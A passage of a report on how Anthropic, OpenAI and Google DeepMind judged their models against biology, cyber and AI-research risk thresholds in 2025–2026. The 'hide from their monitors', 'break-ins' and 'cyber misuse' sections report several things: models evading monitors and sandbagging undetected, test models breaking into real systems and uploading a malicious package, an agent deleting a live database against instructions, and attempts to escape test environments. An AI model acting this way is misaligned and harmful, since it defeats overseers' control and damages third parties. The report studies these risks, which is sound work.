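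If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the release, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. This evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but a company cannot have such evidence when it decides whether to release its next model.

### Mythos and the two biology thresholds

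Anthropic's models next made a big advance in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores for Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) but only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so most of the improvement had come by April.

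Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a limited set of partners and gave everyone else Claude Fable 5, the same model with additional filters. According to Anthropic (2026), these filters cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work that accelerates frontier AI development. In one test, an automated attacker completed most of the offensive cyber tasks with Opus 4.8 but only 5 percent with Fable 5. The filter on AI development guards against a kind of autonomy risk, and Anthropic's 2025 safeguards included no similar safeguard.

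Anthropic took these steps on cyberattacks even though its August 2026 Risk Report left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Mowshowitz calls that omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Someone who read only the threshold findings would miss a danger that led Anthropic to restrict access to its best models.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds in biology. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treats all its models since June 2026 as having reached CB-1. But in its summaries for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was still "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" this threshold. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, however, Anthropic judged that the model does have CB-1 capabilities. Neither statement comes with a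 new trial that would settle the question. More than a year after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic was still acting mainly out of caution.

| Date | Model | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Below CBRN-4, but less clearly than Anthropic would like | Below the entry-level researcher threshold; automated cutoffs roughly reached |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Released under ASL-3 | Below the same threshold, mainly on staff judgment |
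| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, "a much less clear judgment" than before | Well below Anthropic's engineers |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | No sustained doubling of progress due to AI |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | No sustained doubling of progress due to AI |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 | Below the threshold |

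The higher biology threshold is becoming as hard to rule out as the lower one was in 2025. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because expert testers found that the model had few original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made errors that users from other fields did not notice.

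*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the corresponding results for Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was probably below CB-2, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have put it above that threshold. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that the finding for Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on tests with human participants, which are slow to run. The latest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May.

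### Whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress

Anthropic changed its AI-research threshold in July 2026. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), reaching the new threshold requires Anthropic's models to be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to something like faster growth in computing power.

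In September, Anthropic wrote that it had seen no sustained doubling due to AI and that Opus 5.5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent on an internal test made from real engineering problems, and Anthropic thinks a model that could substitute for its staff would score about 85 percent. But in early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

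METR published its own investigation in the same week. A small team had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main results. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

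These figures are so close to the threshold that its wording matters. If AI accounted for 80 percent of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic was just short of the threshold if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but over it if AI only has to be a plausible cause, which is how Cotra reads the policy.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible"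 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Four days after METR's publications, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz disagrees, though he accepts the company's other conclusions about it.

Cotra argues that doubling the rate of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double total progress if they normally supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two thirds.

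Better methods depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the work. To improve methods two to three times as fast, researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. She raises this to roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, although METR's trial with programmers gives some reason to distrust such estimates.

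A tenfold speed-up is compatible with Anthropic's statement about its research staff, since a model may do most of a job very quickly and still need a person for the rest. But if Cotra is roughly right, a company whose rate of progress has doubled has already handed much of its research to AI, so the threshold would be a rather late warning.

The methods for judging autonomy have changed too. In 2025 developers gave a model tasks and counted how many it solved. By November 2026 the main evidence about Anthropic was how fast the whole company was improving its models, which outsiders can measure only with its help. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

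### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI gave the same reason as it had for biology in 2025, writing in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule this out.

Seven months later, OpenAI was no longer in doubt. Its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

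OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests showed significant progress in programming and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026). The pause fits OpenAI's promise to halt development of any model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A criminal could use the ability behind the Critical finding, but so could the model on its own, so the finding does not fall only under misuse. OpenAI writes that it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards for use inside the company, which OpenAI's framework requires at this level. OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of the model and monitors everything the model does with tools, with alerts to staff who can stop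 the work. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely. OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025 had mostly been aimed at people outside the company, such as customers and thieves.

OpenAI's overview of the most important safety facts about GPT-6 Astra mentions no threshold for AI self-improvement and does not revisit whether the 2025 models had really reached High in biology. So the firmest threshold finding OpenAI announced in this period was in a category where it had placed both of its 2025 models below High.

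### Google DeepMind's answer on biology

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind clearly settled whether its model had reached a biological risk threshold. In August 2025, it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL) for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In November, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". The company has not published that analysis.

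Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN. Outside testers found that it could save time for technically trained users, but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, which was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum. The company kept its biological safeguards on as a precaution.

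Like Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but it did not reach the critical capability level. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's older set and none of the 13 in a new, harder set. On AI research, it was still well below the alert threshold. It passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth, the same numbers as Deep Think.

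By autumn 2026, Google DeepMind had still not declared that any of its models had reached an autonomy threshold. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the critical capability levels (CCLs) for accelerating and automating AI research as not reached. The company estimated a roughly 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind would report a crossing by the end of 2027.

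In October 2026 Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Argon had scored above the earlier trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview the following month that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). AI's help could be a major factor without producing a significant speed-up, but the two statements are hard to reconcile without figures.

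Google DeepMind and Anthropic may really have diverged, or they may be measuring different things. Either way, a claim that AI has or has not begun to accelerate AI research applies only to a particular company.

### How the new definitions break the series

Anthropic and Google DeepMind rewrote their thresholds after the mid-2025 decisions, which makes it hard to track a single danger from year to year.

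| Threshold | Mid-2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower biology | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make, obtain or deploy CBRN weapons | CB-1: significantly helps such people make known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, higher biology | CBRN-4: substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons |
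| Anthropic, AI research | Replaces an entry-level researcher, or fits two years of average progress into one | Progress at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor | Helps low to medium resourced actors enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |

The change in Google DeepMind's biology threshold matters most for the 2025 findings. Deep Think had reached the old alert threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a decline in biology ability does not explain why the alert went away. Google DeepMind explains that it now considers the harm a model would add in the real world instead of focusing mainly on the model's abilities, which is probably a better approach.

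Anthropic's old upper threshold for AI research used the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, while the new one uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The fastest pace in a period cannot be slower than the average, so the new threshold is probably higher. But Anthropic can now treat the threshold as reached when it expects the pace to double, before it has doubled.

In its published findings, Anthropic no longer compares its models with entry-level researchers. Since June 2026, it has compared them with its research scientists and engineers in general, or with large teams of top researchers. A model could have become able to do a junior researcher's job during 2026 without any of these findings recording it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, so within about six months the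 results had again stopped being comparable with earlier ones.

Some comparisons are still possible because a company kept the same test. At Anthropic, the best example is the set of cutoffs for the entry-level researcher threshold. Opus 4 missed most of them in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 roughly reached them in November. On that evidence, biology was the first field, by about six months, in which Anthropic could no longer take reassurance from test scores.

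### Models that can hide from their monitors

None of the three companies has announced that a model can undermine human control, but the evidence has changed since 2025. That year, Opus 4 could carry out a harmful task alongside an ordinary one, but the monitoring system always caught it. In 2026, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 49 percent of attempts on one test of this kind when the monitor did not have access to the model's written reasoning. The monitor almost always caught the model when it had that access, as it does in Anthropic's normal practice.

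OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Astra had therefore become more able to evade control, but in OpenAI's tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor when nobody told it to.

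Anthropic no longer relies on a single threshold for autonomy risk. It treats "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a threat model that applies to its current models, and estimates the size of the risk. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to saying that an autonomy risk category covers its models. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" because of events during its own testing.

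### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company was testing the models' cyberattack abilities and had told them they were in a simulation. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

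Anthropic's testers had asked for attacks, so these incidents were partly accidents of the test set-up. But Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Their behaviour therefore differs from the patient deception described in the thresholds for undermining human control.

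Other developers had similar incidents. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, which surprised OpenAI's officials. OpenAI said in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed that one of its models also got into another company's systems during testing. Google confirmed the same of Gemini. British AI safety testers separately reported that models had targeted real people.

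To do this, the models needed strong hacking skills, internet access and poor judgment about where they were. They did not need to cross an AI-research threshold, and Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 well below the level of its engineers only weeks before the first disclosure. The incidents also happened during testing inside the companies, and METR had warned in 2025 that a check before release would come too late for risks at that stage. Anthropic's August report likewise argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers.

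Later models did better on tests that Anthropic designed with these incidents in mind. In scenarios meant to tempt it, Opus 5.5 tried to cross the boundaries of its test environment in 1.5 percent of cases. Anthropic rated all of those attempts low in severity, and the model reported them afterwards.

### Cyber misuse

Criminals and spies were using models for cyberattacks a year before these break-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a group Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic detected that campaign in September and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

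Both cases came before OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, and both involved models from Anthropic, which had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic may well have been right to judge that Opus 4 was not catastrophically dangerous in this field, because extorting 17 organisations is a serious crime but far from a catastrophe. However, thresholds set at the level of catastrophe give no warning of the lesser harms that come before it.

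Models' own behaviour was also causing small harms by then. In July 2025 a programming agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, though nobody had misused the agent and the customer had told it to change nothing (*Fortune*, *AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, 2025). It is hard to say that misuse caused harm at this scale before misaligned behaviour did, since both were happening that summer.

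### Biological attacks

There appears to be no public case of a language model helping someone carry out a biological attack. This is only weak reassurance, because such attacks would be rare even if models made them much easier. If AI-aided attacks happened once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in the year and a half after May 2025 would be about 86 percent. Even at one every two years, which would be a terrible rate, the chance would be about 47 percent.

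The safeguards may also have worked. If the filters on Opus 4 and its successors blocked someone who would otherwise have succeeded, the public record would look the same. Governments and companies may know of failed attempts they have not made public. The laboratory trials with novices suggest a simpler explanation, that the models of 2025 did not help beginners enough to make much difference.

### Whether harm followed the order of the thresholds

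The harms did not arrive in the order in which the companies activated their safeguards.

| | First precautionary finding | Firm finding | First known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | May 2025 | None that all the evidence supports; one company found its model below the threshold | None known |
| Cyberattacks | Alert in June 2025; High in February 2026 | Critical in September 2026 | By August 2025 |
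| AI research and undermining control | Written safety case in February 2026 | None; disputed at Anthropic since November 2026 | Small accidents by July 2025; break-ins during tests by July 2026 |

AI developers activated biological safeguards first, but biological misuse of AI has caused no known harm. Cyberattacks caused serious harm while the companies still rated cyber risk below their thresholds or had no threshold for it. A defender of the 2025 order could argue that the order of catastrophic harms is still untested, because the thresholds concern catastrophes and nothing in the last column comes close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

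The smaller harms mostly appeared where there was more opportunity to cause them. Many people want to break into computers, the work can pay well, and an attacker who fails can quickly try again using only a laptop. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and doing so requires a laboratory. Cyber misuse would therefore have appeared first even if the models had been equally good at helping with both. The models that broke into real systems also had the opportunity, because their developers had asked them to attack something and had left them able to reach the internet.
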